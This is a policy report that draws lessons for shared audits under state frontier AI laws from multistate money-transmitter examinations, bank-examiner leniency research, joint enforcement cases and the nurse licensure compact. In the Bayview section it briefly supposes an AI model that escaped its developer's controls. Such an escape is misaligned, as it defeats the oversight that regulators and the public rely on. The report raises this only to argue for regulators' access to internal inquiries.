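A state can take part in the examination, accept its results entirely, or rely on them while adding limited requirements of its own, which CSBS calls leveraging. Suppose four states examine a transmitter licensed in 45. Any of the other 41 that has signed the 2012 agreement can submit a written request for the finished report, which the examining states already have permission to share. One state might accept the report and do nothing more, while another might rely on it for the company's finances and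 separately check compliance with its own refund rule.

Under CSBS's accreditation standards, an agency that accepts another state's examination report should have a written policy for checking that the company also complies with the laws of the agency's own state. Reviewers also ask whether the agency tells the company that it has accepted the examination. Agencies should examine every licensee at least once every 60 months, and a new licensee within 24 months. An accepted report can count as the examination for either deadline, but for a new licensee it must be no more than 24 months old.

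The same three choices would work for AI audits. If New York copied the Illinois audit requirement, it could agree on the scope with Illinois and the auditor beforehand, accept the finished report as is, or accept it and ask the developer for extra evidence on incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not cover. The last option looks the most useful, since the extra evidence would usually be short. But the age limit for reports would have to be much shorter than 24 months, because a report on the models a developer ran in 2028 would be a poor guide to its 2030 models.

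### What the counts show

CSBS's board approved a pilot in 2018. Five states examined one national money transmitter, and by 2020 another 12 had accepted their report. In September 2020, CSBS announced in *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms* (2020) that the full program would start in 2021. It would cover 78 companies that operated in 40 or more states and together moved more than $1 trillion a year. According to CSBS's *Large Fintechs and Other Payments Companies Move to a Single Exam* (2021), 13 of them finished or began examinations in the first quarter of 2021. The states completed or scheduled 58 examinations in 2023 and conducted 85 in 2025. CSBS dates the mortgage program to 2023.

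According to CSBS's slides, repeat examinations fell from 48% of all examinations in 2016 to 45% in 2018, 32% in 2020 and 7% by mid-November 2021. (The 2018 figure matches the calculation above, so "repeat" probably means a second or later examination of the same company in one year.) The latest annual report gives 5%. The share had begun to fall before the program started, but most of the drop came in the program's first year. The number of joint examinations may hardly have changed, since states had already conducted 85 in 2018. The main change was that states stopped running separate examinations.

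States sometimes skipped a repeat examination without accepting another state's report. In the pilot, 17 states either examined the company or accepted the report. A money transmitter operating nationally would have had licenses in many more states, and in October 2019 CSBS reported that no state planned a second examination. The remaining states apparently neither examined the company nor accepted the report.

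The same was probably true in 2021. By November, states had indicated 235 acceptances. That is an average of 18 per examination if they covered only the 13 examinations begun by March, and fewer if they covered more. A company in the program operates in at least 40 states, so a typical team of four would leave at least 36 others. On average, about half of those or more had not accepted the examination.

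It is normal for a state to do nothing for a year when it only has to examine a company every five years. That would be harder to excuse under a law that required a yearly audit. A state's AI office would have to record that it had read and accepted a report so that the developer would know whether it had met that state's requirement.

These figures come from CSBS, which runs the program, and they count avoided examinations rather than hours saved or violations found. Executives at Western Union and PayPal praised the program in CSBS's announcements. The figures and the praise are decent evidence that the program reduced the burden on companies, but they are little evidence of whether one team finds as much as several would.

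### An agreement to try

According to CSBS's slides, states that stay out of a joint examination only "agree to strive to accept" the result in place of their own on-site examination. A state that sends its own examiners anyway has not clearly broken that commitment. Under the 2012 agreement, each state is "solely responsible" for deciding whether to rely on the others and can withdraw with 90 days' notice. The agreement also acknowledges that a regulator may lack the power to waive requirements in its own state's law.

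This weak promise has worked fairly well, mostly because accepting another state's examination saves work. Nebraska, for instance, supervises about 200 mortgage lenders and cannot easily examine them all on its own. By 2019, 49 states and territories had signed the agreement.

Accreditation adds only a little pressure on agencies to share and accept reports. Reviewers score an agency from 0 to 3 on each standard, where 2 means it meets the standard. Under the passing score proposed for the section on examinations, an agency that earned a 2 on everything else could score 0 for sharing and accepting reports and still pass.

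States still examine money transmitters separately. The Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's *Money Transmitter Examinations Overview* describes the state's own full-scope examinations, which Georgia law lets the department conduct as often as necessary. These examinations do not necessarily duplicate joint work, since nearly half of all licensed transmitters in 2019 were licensed in only one state and still needed to be examined. Kevin Hagler, then Georgia's commissioner and the chair of CSBS, said in 2021 that he saw no need to duplicate other states' examinations.

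New York's Department of Financial Services matters more here because of its coming role in AI oversight. It uses the results of joint supervision. In March 2025 it joined a multistate task force's action against a money transmitter, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Joins Multistate Action Against Money Transmitter for Financial and Licensing Violations* (2025). That July, it and five other states reached a $4.2 million settlement with a New York transmitter. National Law Review's *NYDFS and Other State Regulators Impose $4.2 Million Penalty* reports that the settlement resulted from a multistate examination. It is less clear whether the department supplies examiners to One Company, One Exam or accepts reports in place of its own examinations. New York has shown that it will help punish violations found by a joint team, but that is a smaller commitment than giving up its own examination.

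In the 2009 agreement, the other states also promise, as far as their laws allow, not to take action against the lead state over matters the agreement covers. Few states would volunteer to lead without some protection like this, but it leaves an accepting state with little recourse if the lead state does poor work.

### Would a lead state go easy on its own companies?

A state that accepts another state's examination also accepts the examiner's standards, so if the lead state is lenient, every state relying on it would miss the same problems. Bank supervision offers unusually good evidence about how often this might happen.

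Comparing agencies' average ratings would reveal little about how lenient each agency is, because banks can choose their supervisors by choosing between a state and a national charter. An agency that gives many good ratings might be lenient, or it might supervise healthier banks. A 1994 federal law allowed a better comparison because it led state and federal examiners to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The turns followed a schedule that did not depend on the bank's condition, so if the same banks consistently got worse ratings from federal examiners, the banks' health could not be the reason.

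Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare federal and state ratings from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and only banks with a 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, or about 1.6 federal downgrades for every state one, which the paper's summary rounds up to "almost twice as frequently". The gap was wider for banks that the Federal Reserve shared with the states, where its examiners made 73% of the downgrades. State examiners gave 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

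State and federal examiners differed most over the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that leaves the most room for judgment. The Illinois test of substantial compliance also leaves a lot of room for judgment.

Banks were more likely to end up in serious trouble if federal examiners had previously rated them more harshly than state examiners had, which suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too strict. The likelihood was 40% higher when the gap between the two ratings was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) larger. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital after federal examinations, and they did not lend less. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove that state leniency caused the trouble.

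The study's best explanation for the leniency was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider. Money and skill mattered too, since states that spent more on training examiners were closer to the federal standard. State examiners were also more lenient toward larger banks, which employ more people, pay higher fees to state supervisors and can more easily afford to switch to a national charter. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had named capture by the industry as a partial explanation in the first version of the paper.

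The study also covers the start of the rotation, when state and federal examiners went from overseeing these banks at the same time to taking turns. Compared with similar national banks, whose supervision did not change much, the rotating banks had lower expenses, received better ratings, and reported fewer bad loans. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weaker supervision, assuming that the stricter examiner's view had prevailed when both were involved. Removing duplicate examinations therefore saved money but probably made supervision less rigorous, which is a warning for any plan to replace several audits with one.

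CSBS objected strongly to the 2012 version. It argued that state and federal agencies consult each other throughout, so a joint examination's rating cannot be credited to one of them, and that a harsher rating is not necessarily correct. But consultation should make the two sets of ratings more alike, so it is unlikely to explain a persistent gap. The 2013 results also held when the researchers left out the larger banks that state examiners and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examined jointly. CSBS's caution about harsh ratings is fair, though the later trouble at leniently rated banks counts against it.

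The study compares states with federal agencies, but it is still relevant to choosing a lead state because the researchers estimated the gap for each state separately and found large differences. Similar companies could expect noticeably easier examinations from some states than from others.

California would be an obvious lead state for frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, and the money transmitter program gives the home state a special invitation to take part. But California has the most to lose if a developer cuts jobs or moves away, and the developers are among its largest companies. The banking study doesn't show that California's officials would be lenient, but they would face the pressures that best explained leniency among bank examiners. Illinois, which has an audit mandate, is the other obvious candidate, and it has less at stake because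 none of these companies is based there.

The comparison with banking is not exact, because AI developers will choose their own auditors. A developer could choose a lenient auditor before any state official was involved. A lead state's own leniency would matter later, when it decided whether to question a weak report or penalize a deviation.

States could reduce the risk by inviting the home state to take part but not lead. They could also rotate the lead, as state and federal bank examiners do, but they would learn little from this about which states were lenient. The banking study used 15 years of examinations at a large number of banks, whereas only a handful of AI developers are likely to need an audit each year.

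States would learn more by deliberately repeating some of the work. CSBS treats the remaining 5% of repeat examinations as waste, but they can also show whether the first team missed something. States that shared an AI audit could choose one developer at random each year and have a different auditor redo part of the work without seeing the first auditor's conclusions. If the second auditor found material deviations that the first had left out, the other states would have good reason to question the first auditor's other reports.

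## What joint supervision caught and what it missed

One team can examine a company for 40 states with far less work than 40 separate teams would need, but the states gain little if that team misses problems. The best public evidence on how well joint teams catch problems comes from enforcement cases in which many states acted together against a mortgage company or a money transmitter.

These cases show how joint supervision can fail but not how often it does. Regulators publish a settlement when they catch something, but nobody publishes a count of what examiners missed. Some successes are not made public either, because examination reports are confidential and a company may fix a problem once examiners point it out. Companies also tend to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, so most of the findings are the regulators' version of events.

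### Ocwen's escrow records

Ocwen Financial was a large mortgage servicer in Florida. A servicer collects borrowers' monthly payments and usually holds part of the money in escrow to pay their property tax and insurance. Between 2010 and 2014 the number of loans Ocwen serviced rose sevenfold, to 2.8 million, partly because it bought another large servicer. State regulators came to believe that Ocwen's *system of record*, the software that holds the official figures for every loan, was too unreliable to produce accurate escrow statements.

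Six states examined Ocwen's servicing from 2013 to 2015 with the Multistate Mortgage Committee, and in 2015 regulators began telling the company to invest in a new system. Nearly a dozen officials described what happened next in American Banker's *Why regulators waited years before hitting Ocwen again* (2017). Ocwen assured them it was fixing the problems but kept the old system and relied on manual workarounds, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said caused more errors. In December 2016 the states tried a confidential agreement that required accurate escrow accounts. They also demanded an independent audit of about 2.5 million loans. Ocwen said this would cost $1.5 billion and offered to audit 457 loans instead, later raising its offer to roughly 1,200.

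The talks failed, and on April 20, 2017, 22 states issued coordinated orders against Ocwen. By mid-May, 31 states had acted. Ocwen called the actions politically motivated. Regulators had first told the company to replace its system about two years earlier, and Melanie Hall, the Montana commissioner who led the talks, said they had been giving Ocwen time to fix the issues.

Ocwen settled with the states on broadly similar terms. According to the Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance's *Consent Order* (2017), the company agreed to move all its loans to a new system, acquire no new servicing rights until April 30, 2018, and pay an independent auditor to test about 9,000 loan files at an estimated cost of at least $4.4 million. The test covered about one loan in 280, at about $490 a file. At that rate, the audit the states first wanted would have cost about $1.2 billion, so Ocwen's estimate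 was not absurd.

New York, California and a 2014 national mortgage settlement had each already led to an independent monitor at Ocwen, and the company's costs for monitors under its settlements reached $177.5 million. When the states acted, a company spokesman said it was hard to reconcile the monitors' findings with the allegations. Regulators replied that the monitors had not been in a position to verify the system of record. New York had concentrated on backdated foreclosure letters, and the national monitor had tested 34 measures of how Ocwen handled foreclosures and struggling borrowers, so both monitors could do their jobs well and still miss errors in the underlying data.

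An AI auditor who accepted a developer's test logs without checking them would make the same mistake. The Illinois report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, and a second state considering whether to accept the report should read that description first.

Governments still duplicated some work despite the coordinated orders. The CFPB also sued Ocwen on April 20, and Florida's attorney general filed a very similar suit in the same court that day, with the next case number, according to JD Supra's *The CFPB's Enforcement Case against Ocwen Financial Corporation*. Florida's suit was still open at the end of 2018 and eventually led to a separate settlement, which the Florida Attorney General's *More Than $11 Million Secured for Consumers to Address Ocwen Mortgage Issues* describes. Connecticut based its order on an investigation and examination under its own statutes, according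 to the Connecticut Department of Banking's *Ocwen Loan Servicing*.

By April 2017 the US Treasury had paid Ocwen $599.4 million in incentives for helping struggling borrowers, more than the roughly $500 million Ocwen had paid in settlements and fines. Christy Romero, the special inspector general for the bailout program that funded the incentives, told American Banker that there was a "pattern of breaking the rules".

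### Bayview's withheld documents

Bayview Asset Management, another Florida company, controlled three licensed mortgage companies that shared its computer systems. In October 2021 an employee downloaded malware during a web search, and between October 27 and December 7 an intruder copied data from the network. The companies eventually told about 5.8 million people that the intruder might have their personal information, but did not notify every state mortgage regulator on time.

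The joint order, published as Massachusetts Division of Banks' *Bayview Asset Management LLC and Affiliates Consent Order* (2024), gives an unusually full chronology. California, Florida, Maryland and Washington began a joint cybersecurity examination around April 1, 2022, covering January 2020 to September 2022. In their report of May 4, 2023, they criticized the companies for patching software inadequately, tracking equipment and known vulnerabilities poorly, and leaving some personal data unencrypted. The order is dated December 31, 2024. The examination started about four months after the theft ended, the report came 13 months later, and the penalty came 20 months after that. The order contains no claim that any of these weaknesses let the intruder in.

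Fifty-three agencies shared in the $20 million penalty, of which $370,600 covered administrative costs. They acted because the companies' security was weak and because the companies had withheld information or sent redacted documents early in the examination, according to CSBS's *Background Information for $20M Multistate Penalty with Bayview Companies* (2025). The companies claimed that some of the material was legally privileged, meaning protected by law from disclosure. Regulators insist in the order that they are entitled to see even privileged reports on the cause of a breach, and that showing them these reports does not end the privilege.

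CSBS's *State Regulators Levy $20 Million Penalty* says the companies delayed supervision, but not by how much. The companies said they had complied with every request by the date of the order. The states had strong leverage because the three companies together held 192 active licenses. An AI developer could also claim privilege over an internal inquiry into a model that had escaped its controls, and an auditor paid by the developer would have no license it could threaten to revoke.

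State regulators duplicated little of the work on Bayview because one examination led to one report and one order. The order also settled whose cybersecurity rules the companies should follow, which might have divided the regulators. The companies must follow both the federal rule and New York's regulation, so one state's regulation now governs how they protect customers everywhere. An independent assessor must check their programs against both sets of rules, and check again after they fix any problems.

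### Sigue's unpaid transfers

Sigue, a California-based company, sold money orders and sent remittances for customers in nearly every state. Its finances deteriorated sharply in late 2023, and by the end of January 2024 it had stopped accepting new transfers. It owed about $4.9 million to customers in the 41 jurisdictions that signed the first joint order and had no free assets to pay them all, according to Massachusetts Division of Banks' *Sigue Corporation Consent Order* (2024). California did not sign, and San Fernando Sun (2024) reported another 8,232 unpaid transfers there, worth more than $1.7 million, an average of a little over $200.

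Sigue is a troubling case for joint supervision because it failed the basic financial tests that money transmitter laws exist to enforce. It lacked the required net worth and did not hold enough approved assets to cover what it owed its customers. CSBS's *State Regulators Order Sigue Corp. to Cease Money Transmission Activities* credits a joint effort led by Arkansas, Georgia, Massachusetts, Texas and Vermont with identifying the company's financial position. But the joint orders cite no earlier examination that caught the decline. They describe an investigation that began after regulators became aware of it, when Sigue was already short of money.

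The states then moved fairly quickly, issuing the joint order on March 22, 2024, about seven weeks after Sigue stopped operating. By then, ordering Sigue to stop taking customers' money had little effect. The order was useful because it required Sigue to preserve its records and sign declarations that states could use to claim on its surety bonds for unpaid customers. Karyn Tierney, an Arkansas regulator, noted that a state with a single affected customer could offer the same remedy as a state with thousands. This is an advantage because a small agency might not otherwise spend much effort on one lost transfer.

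The joint investigation ended a year later. The Massachusetts Division of Banks' *Settlement Agreement and Consent Order* (2025) imposed a $1 million penalty in 36 equal shares but suspended all of it. The penalty would be waived after two years if Sigue helped with bond claims and kept a public notice on its website. The states had little reason to expect to collect the money, since Sigue could not pay its customers.

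Several states did the same work separately:

- Washington had issued its own order on March 15, a week before the joint one, according to Washington State Department of Financial Institutions (2024).
- California signed its own interim order on the same day as the other states. California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Final Consent Order* of January 2025 contains essentially the same three findings as the joint settlement, which came two months later. It carries a separate $300,000 penalty, also suspended.
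- Georgia, Illinois and Texas signed the first joint order but not the final one, while New York signed only the final one.

The outcomes also differed slightly. California had Sigue's subsidiary GroupEx give up its license, whereas the joint settlement left open for now whether Sigue's owner could run GroupEx. The first joint order did handle overlapping orders well. States that had already acted kept their own orders in force but agreed to treat Sigue as complying with them as long as it complied with the joint order. States with frontier AI laws could use the same clause if two of them ordered a developer to fix the same lapse.

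### ACI's test with real accounts

ACI Payments runs Speedpay, a service that homeowners used to schedule payments to the mortgage company Mr. Cooper. In April 2021 ACI tested Speedpay with live customer data. The test sent real payment orders to customers' banks and took $2.3 billion from the accounts of 480,000 people, some of whom then faced overdraft fees.

Regulators found out because ACI told them. They then opened a joint investigation, and officials from Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Texas led the enforcement action. In 2023, about two years after the test, 44 state agencies fined the company $10 million for what one regulator called its "lack of internal controls". They also ordered it to report to a committee of state regulators for two years, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Settle with ACI Payments, Inc. for Unauthorized Transactions*.

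Fifty state attorneys general, coordinating with the regulators, levied another $10 million. The CFPB issued its own order with a $25 million penalty, according to its *ACI Worldwide Corp. and ACI Payments, Inc.* One faulty test therefore cost the company $45 million in three sets of settlements. The agencies enforce different laws, so the settlements were not entirely redundant. The CFPB relied on federal statutes about electronic payments and unfair practices, while the state regulators supervise ACI as a licensed money transmitter. But each group had to establish the same facts, and the company had to negotiate with all three.

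### Wise and Block

A better example of prevention is the American business of the international payments company Wise, the New York transmitter that settled with six states in July 2025. State examiners reviewed its operations from July 2022 to September 2023 and discovered weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering controls in 2024, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Wise to pay $4.2M, boost AML oversight in 6-state settlement*. The regulators described a potential for misuse of the service, so the examination seems to have found the weaknesses before any public disaster exposed them. Wise agreed to hire an independent monitor, but the settlement came 22 months after the end of the period that examiners reviewed.

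Block, the owner of the payment app Cash App, settled similar charges with 48 state regulators in 2025. Seven states led the action, according to New Mexico Regulation and Licensing Department's *New Mexico joins $80 million enforcement action against Block, Inc., Cash App*. Each regulator received about $1.6 million, according to Pennsylvania Department of Banking and Securities' *DoBS Joins $80 Million Settlement Against Block, Inc.'s Cash App*. Block had nine months to submit an independent consultant's report on its controls and another 12 months to correct any problems the consultant found. Cash App, which has more than 50 million users, could thus take 21 months after the settlement to finish fixing its controls.

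### Four kinds of failure

| | Regulators learned of the problem | Joint action | Agencies in it | Joint penalty | Still done twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocwen | By 2015 | April 2017 | 22 states at first, 31 by mid-May | Varied by state | Federal and Florida lawsuits, Connecticut's own examination |
| ACI | After the test of April 2021 | 2023 | 44 | $10 million | Separate penalties from attorneys general and the CFPB |
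| Sigue | Around its collapse in early 2024 | March 2024, final in March 2025 | 41 at first | $1 million, suspended | Washington's and California's own orders |
| Bayview | After the breach of late 2021 | December 2024 | 53 | $20 million | Little among state regulators |
| Wise | In 2024, from an examination | July 2025 | 6 | $4.2 million | Unclear |
| Block | Unclear | 2025 | 48 | $80 million | Unclear |

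Regulators learned too late of the problems at ACI, Bayview and Sigue. Joint supervision failed to prevent them, but there is little sign that it caused them. No state is on record as having spotted them alone, and a state that sent its own examiners every few years could easily have missed a careless test or an unpatched server. Still, fewer examinations mean fewer chances to notice problems, as the study of bank examiners by Agarwal and colleagues suggests. This concern is strongest for Sigue, because any examiner can check whether a company has enough money.

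The states knew about the problem at Ocwen but acted slowly, and joint work may have contributed to the delay. They were bargaining as a group, which can let a company keep offering small concessions while the members decide whether they have had enough. New York and California had each acted alone against Ocwen in earlier years, over other matters. But regulators had another reason to hesitate, which would have applied to a single state as well. If Ocwen lost its licenses or went bankrupt, few other companies could take over its most troubled loans. A state would face much the same difficulty if it found a serious lapse at a frontier developer that its hospitals and agencies relied on.

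Joint supervision clearly helped when Bayview withheld records. Companies can also refuse to cooperate with smaller groups of states. In September 2025, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Texas settled with a mortgage company over allegations that included failing to comply with an examination, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Four States Settle with Mortgage Company for Alleged Unlicensed Activity* (2025). Bayview's refusal affected only the four states examining it, but it ended up answering to 53 agencies. Any company considering stonewalling a lead state has to consider how all the others will react. This deterrent only works if the other states learn about the refusal, so AI auditors should have to report any refusal to every state that plans to accept the audit.

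Finally, enforcement can be duplicated even when examinations are joint. Joint examinations do not bind attorneys general or federal agencies, and under the cooperative agreements each state keeps its power to punish. In ACI's case, the joint investigation spared the company up to 44 separate inquiries by state regulators but not the other two sets of penalties. Some of this overlap is useful. Florida's separate suit against Ocwen secured money for Florida homeowners, and a second enforcer may act when the first waits too long.

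The same thing could easily happen under the frontier AI laws. From 2028, a developer that breaks its framework will violate the law in all three states, and officials in each could read the audit report published under the Illinois act. A shared audit would spare the developer two more audits, but if the auditor reported a serious deviation, each state could still seek its own penalty based on that finding.

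## The nursing compact: one license recognized in many states

In a joint examination, each state still issues its own license and can decline to rely on the result. State nursing boards, which license and discipline nurses, gave up more of that freedom. The Nurse Licensure Compact requires each member state to let nurses from other member states work there on their existing licenses. Forty-three states and territories have enacted it, but California, New York and Illinois have not.

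### How a multistate license works

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), the boards' joint association, approved the current text of the Nurse Licensure Compact (2015) in May of that year. The system works like this:

1. A nurse applies to the board of the *home state*, the member state where the nurse mainly lives. The applicant must have graduated from an approved nursing program, passed the national licensing test and submitted fingerprints for an FBI check. A felony conviction rules the applicant out, and so does current enrollment in an *alternative program*, in which a board monitors a nurse instead of disciplining them, often for addiction.
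2. The board looks the applicant up in a shared database for licenses and discipline elsewhere, then issues a multistate license.
3. The nurse may now work in every other member state, in person or remotely, but must follow the laws of the state where the patient is. Boards call this right the *privilege to practice*.
4. If the nurse breaks those laws, the board where the patient was can suspend or end the privilege within its own borders. It must promptly report this to the database, whose administrator tells the home state.
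5. Only the home state can act against the license itself. It must treat the report as seriously as if the conduct had happened at home, but it applies its own law. If it restricts the license, the nurse loses the privilege in all the other member states until the restrictions end.

Suppose a Tennessee nurse steals painkillers from a hospital in Texas. Texas can bar the nurse from working there, and Tennessee can adopt Texas's factual findings instead of repeating the investigation. But Tennessee must follow its own procedures, which may take months. In the meantime, the nurse can work in any other member state that has not also barred them.

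A nurse can hold only one multistate license, so someone who moves to another member state has to apply there. *The Nursing Licensure Compact and Its Disciplinary Provisions* (Oyeleye, 2019) describes a nurse whom Texas disciplined for working there on a South Carolina license for three years after moving. An applicant who does not meet the uniform requirements may still get a license valid only in one state. A board can therefore license a nurse with an old felony conviction without imposing that choice on other states.

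A commission on which each state has one vote runs the compact. A majority can adopt rules that have the force of law in every member state, after 60 days' notice and an opportunity for a public hearing. In August 2023, the commission used this power to require nurses to apply for a new license within 60 days of moving, according to the Texas Board of Nursing. If a state neglects its duties, the commission can offer training, sue it in federal court or, as a last resort, expel it by majority vote. These powers go well beyond those in the money transmitter agreements, under which each state promises little more than to try. But member states assess their own compliance every year, so a lax board may well rate itself favorably.

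The database, Nursys, belongs to NCSBN. Member boards must report discipline, refused applications and participation in alternative programs, even when state law makes that participation confidential. They must also report serious open investigations once a preliminary inquiry gives them reason to think a complaint has substance. Only member boards can see open investigations and confidential program participation. Employers and the public can look up a nurse's license and discipline.

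### Nurses who moved faster than their records

The first version of the compact took effect in January 2000, and by 2010 it had 24 members. For *Troubled Nurses Skip From State to State Under Compact*, ProPublica reporters read disciplinary records from Arizona, Kentucky, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia. They found about four dozen nurses whose home licenses stayed clean for months or longer after another member state had barred them.

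In 2007, a hospital in Wausau, Wisconsin, fired one of the nurses in the investigation for stealing painkillers and reported him to the state board and the police. Six months later, prosecutors charged him with six felonies, but by then he was working at a North Carolina hospital on his multistate license. That hospital fired him in April 2008 after he refused a drug test. North Carolina barred him about six months later, and Wisconsin revoked his license in January 2009.

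The compact made his move easier because he needed no permission from North Carolina. A separate application might not have stopped him. North Carolina would have asked Wisconsin about his license, which was still active because Wisconsin had not finished its case. But the wait for a new license might have given Wisconsin time to act, or an alert official might have called his old employer. The compact therefore probably spread some harm that began with Wisconsin's slow investigation.

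In another case the compact did not spread the harm to another state. In January 2006 a nurse anesthetist with a substance abuse problem gave up his privilege to work in North Carolina, but he kept a clean license in Texas, his home state. Nearly two years later he passed out during an operation in Amarillo, Texas, and the Texas board suspended him in September 2008. North Carolina's decision should have been a warning to Texas. The head of the Texas board would not discuss the case, but said that discipline for substance abuse might not begin until a nurse has failed a confidential recovery program. The compact's 2015 text partly deals with this by suspending the multistate privilege during such a program, but that would not have kept him from working in Texas.

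In a third nurse's case, better records would not have been enough. Texas suspended her privilege in September 2006 after she gave a patient undiluted vitamin K too quickly and the patient died soon after. She said that she told the board in Iowa, her home state, and that it chose to do nothing. Her license remained clear, so she could still work in 22 other member states. The same could happen today, because a home state applies its own law to what another state reports.

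Joey Ridenour, who chaired the compact's national board, replied that the compact had led states to communicate more and faster, and that they had disciplined very few nurses for misconduct outside their home states. She also said it was "not a cure-all" and only as good as its members. Her first point is harder to accept than her second, because compact officials did not track how many nurses the home states sanctioned for misconduct elsewhere. Ten member states had disciplined three or fewer visiting nurses in a decade, which may mean that the visitors behaved well or that nobody looked closely.

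States outside the compact had similar trouble. In California, which has never belonged, reporters from ProPublica and the Los Angeles Times found at least 177 nurses with active licenses whom other states had suspended, refused or stripped of a license. The state later found 3,500 whom other states had disciplined in some way. Weber and Ornstein (2010) reported in *Hundreds of nurses have been punished by other states* that California and 12 other states, which together licensed more than 40% of the country's registered nurses, did not send their records to the national database in 2010. California also had a financial reason to stay out, because it charged nurses $60 to confirm their records to another state and earned nearly $1 million from these checks in fiscal 2009.

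So separate licensing did not prevent the failure. But Genell Lee, who ran Alabama's nursing board when Alabama was outside the compact, pointed out that an error under separate licensing affects one state, while an error by a compact state left a nurse free to work across nearly half the country.

### The stricter compact of 2018

Adoption nearly stopped after 2010, with only one more state joining in the next five years, according to American Nurse (2017). The compact's commission, the Interstate Commission of Nurse Licensure Compact Administrators (ICNLCA), blames the old text, which did not require criminal background checks. Its *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025 dates the decision to redraft the compact to 2013 and 2014. Some member states checked applicants' criminal records and others did not, yet all had to admit one another's nurses. Ohio's board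 had refused to join partly for this reason. Ohio law barred anyone convicted of murder or rape from getting a license, and most compact states had no such rule.

The new text added the uniform requirements. It was a separate compact, so every legislature had to vote again, and it would take effect once 26 states had enacted it. North Carolina became the 26th in July 2017, and nurses began working under the new compact on January 19, 2018, 32 months after the boards had approved the text. Nurses who already held multistate licenses could keep them, though they would lose the license after a later disqualifying event, such as a felony conviction. They had to meet the new requirements only if they moved to another state, so a nurse with an old conviction could still practice in other compact states.

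In October 2017, four of the 25 original members had not re-enacted the compact. Colorado, New Mexico and Wisconsin were members by 2019, but Rhode Island let its membership lapse in 2018, so its nurses could no longer work in other member states without a second license. The state decided to rejoin after hospital staff shortages in the pandemic, when the governor had to call in the National Guard, according to Providence Business News' *R.I. reenters Nurse Licensure Compact to stave off potential hospital staff shortages*. The governor signed the new law in June 2023, and the Rhode Island Department of Health's *Nurse Licensure Compact Information* gives January 1, 2024 as the date of return, nearly six years after the state left.

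### Operation Nightingale and the limits of a common test

The uniform requirements rely on a diploma and a test result as evidence of a nurse's training. In January 2023, federal investigators announced that thousands of nursing diplomas were false.

Their investigation, Operation Nightingale, led to charges against 25 people and searches in five states, according to the *2023 Operation Nightingale Enforcement Action* (2023) from the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG). The defendants had allegedly sold more than 7,600 false diplomas and transcripts from accredited nursing schools in Florida. Buyers paid an average of about $15,000 between 2016 and 2022, Fortune (2023) reported. They used the documents to qualify for the National Council Licensure Examination (NCLEX), the test every new nurse must pass.

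Prosecutors put the number of buyers who passed the NCLEX at about 2,400. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How did 2,800 nurses with fake degrees pass the NCLEX?*, an official in the inspector general's office put it at about 2,800, or 37% of buyers. Some buyers were already practical nurses who wanted to become registered nurses, and others had worked as nursing assistants or in health care abroad.

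David Benton, then NCSBN's chief executive, defended the NCLEX as a reliable measure of whether someone has the knowledge, skills and abilities to start work safely, but said it does not measure whether they have completed an education program. Florida requires nursing programs to spend at least half of their curriculum on hands-on clinical training, yet a candidate can pass the test without ever having cared for a patient under supervision. The only evidence of that supervision is the school's word. NCSBN introduced a new version of the test in April 2023 to measure clinical judgment better, but it still cannot confirm that the training took place.

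Other boards relied on the school's word because Florida had approved the school. Florida's overall pass rate fell below 70% in some recent years, when the national average was 80% or more, according to The Spokesman-Review. Over five years, about 57% of registered nurse candidates from Florida's for-profit schools passed on the first attempt, compared with 86% from its public schools. Low scores do not prove fraud, because an honest school can teach badly, but they were a reason to inspect the schools. A Florida legislator has called the state's 2009 school accountability law insufficient.

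When the fraud came out, states both inside and outside the compact had to look for buyers:

| | In the compact in 2019 | Action by the state |
|---|---|---|
| New York | No | Told 903 nurses to prove their education or surrender their licenses |
| Maryland | Yes | Reviewed 259 nurses and applicants |
| New Jersey | No | Ordered 46 nurses to stop practicing |
| Delaware | Yes | Annulled 26 licenses |
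| Texas | Yes | Charged 23 nurses |
| Georgia | Yes | Asked 22 nurses to surrender their licenses |
| Washington | No | Rescinded 17 licenses and refused 4 applications |

The compact was clearly not the main channel. New York had by far the largest group, partly because it lets candidates retake the test repeatedly and many buyers took it there. California has never joined the compact, yet its Board of Registered Nursing lists the schools for employers in *Operation Nightingale and the Fraudulent Nursing School Investigation*. Every state was exposed because every state accepted a Florida diploma and an NCLEX result. Becker's Hospital Review's *States take action against nurses tied to degree scheme* reports that 26 of New Jersey's 46 nurses held temporary licenses from a separate emergency program that recognized licenses from elsewhere.

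The compact extended the fraud somewhat. *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, notes that buyers who obtained multistate licenses could work in other member states without a further check. Maryland revoked the privilege to practice there for three nurses, a small part of its 259 names. These three were working, or could have worked, on another state's license.

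Federal investigators, not the compact, exposed the fraud, and they passed names to the states. Nursys records licenses and discipline, so a nurse with a false diploma and a genuine NCLEX pass would have looked like any other. The compact was more useful in the cleanup, because a home state that annulled a multistate license ended the nurse's right to work in every member state at once. But this depended on the home state acting, and the 23 nurses in Texas could keep working while their cases were pending. In its *Statement on Operation Nightingale* (2023), NCSBN says it helped identify and monitor the people involved, and that boards were investigating each case with due process.

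Maryland's cleanup was slow and badly documented. State auditors reported in February 2024 that the board could not document an investigation of any of the 259 people. Of these, 131 had been working in the state's health system. By April 2025 the board had found most of the records and cleared 205 people (79%), but it was still missing files on 26, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Board of Nursing has cleared hundreds of cases of questionable documentation* (2025).

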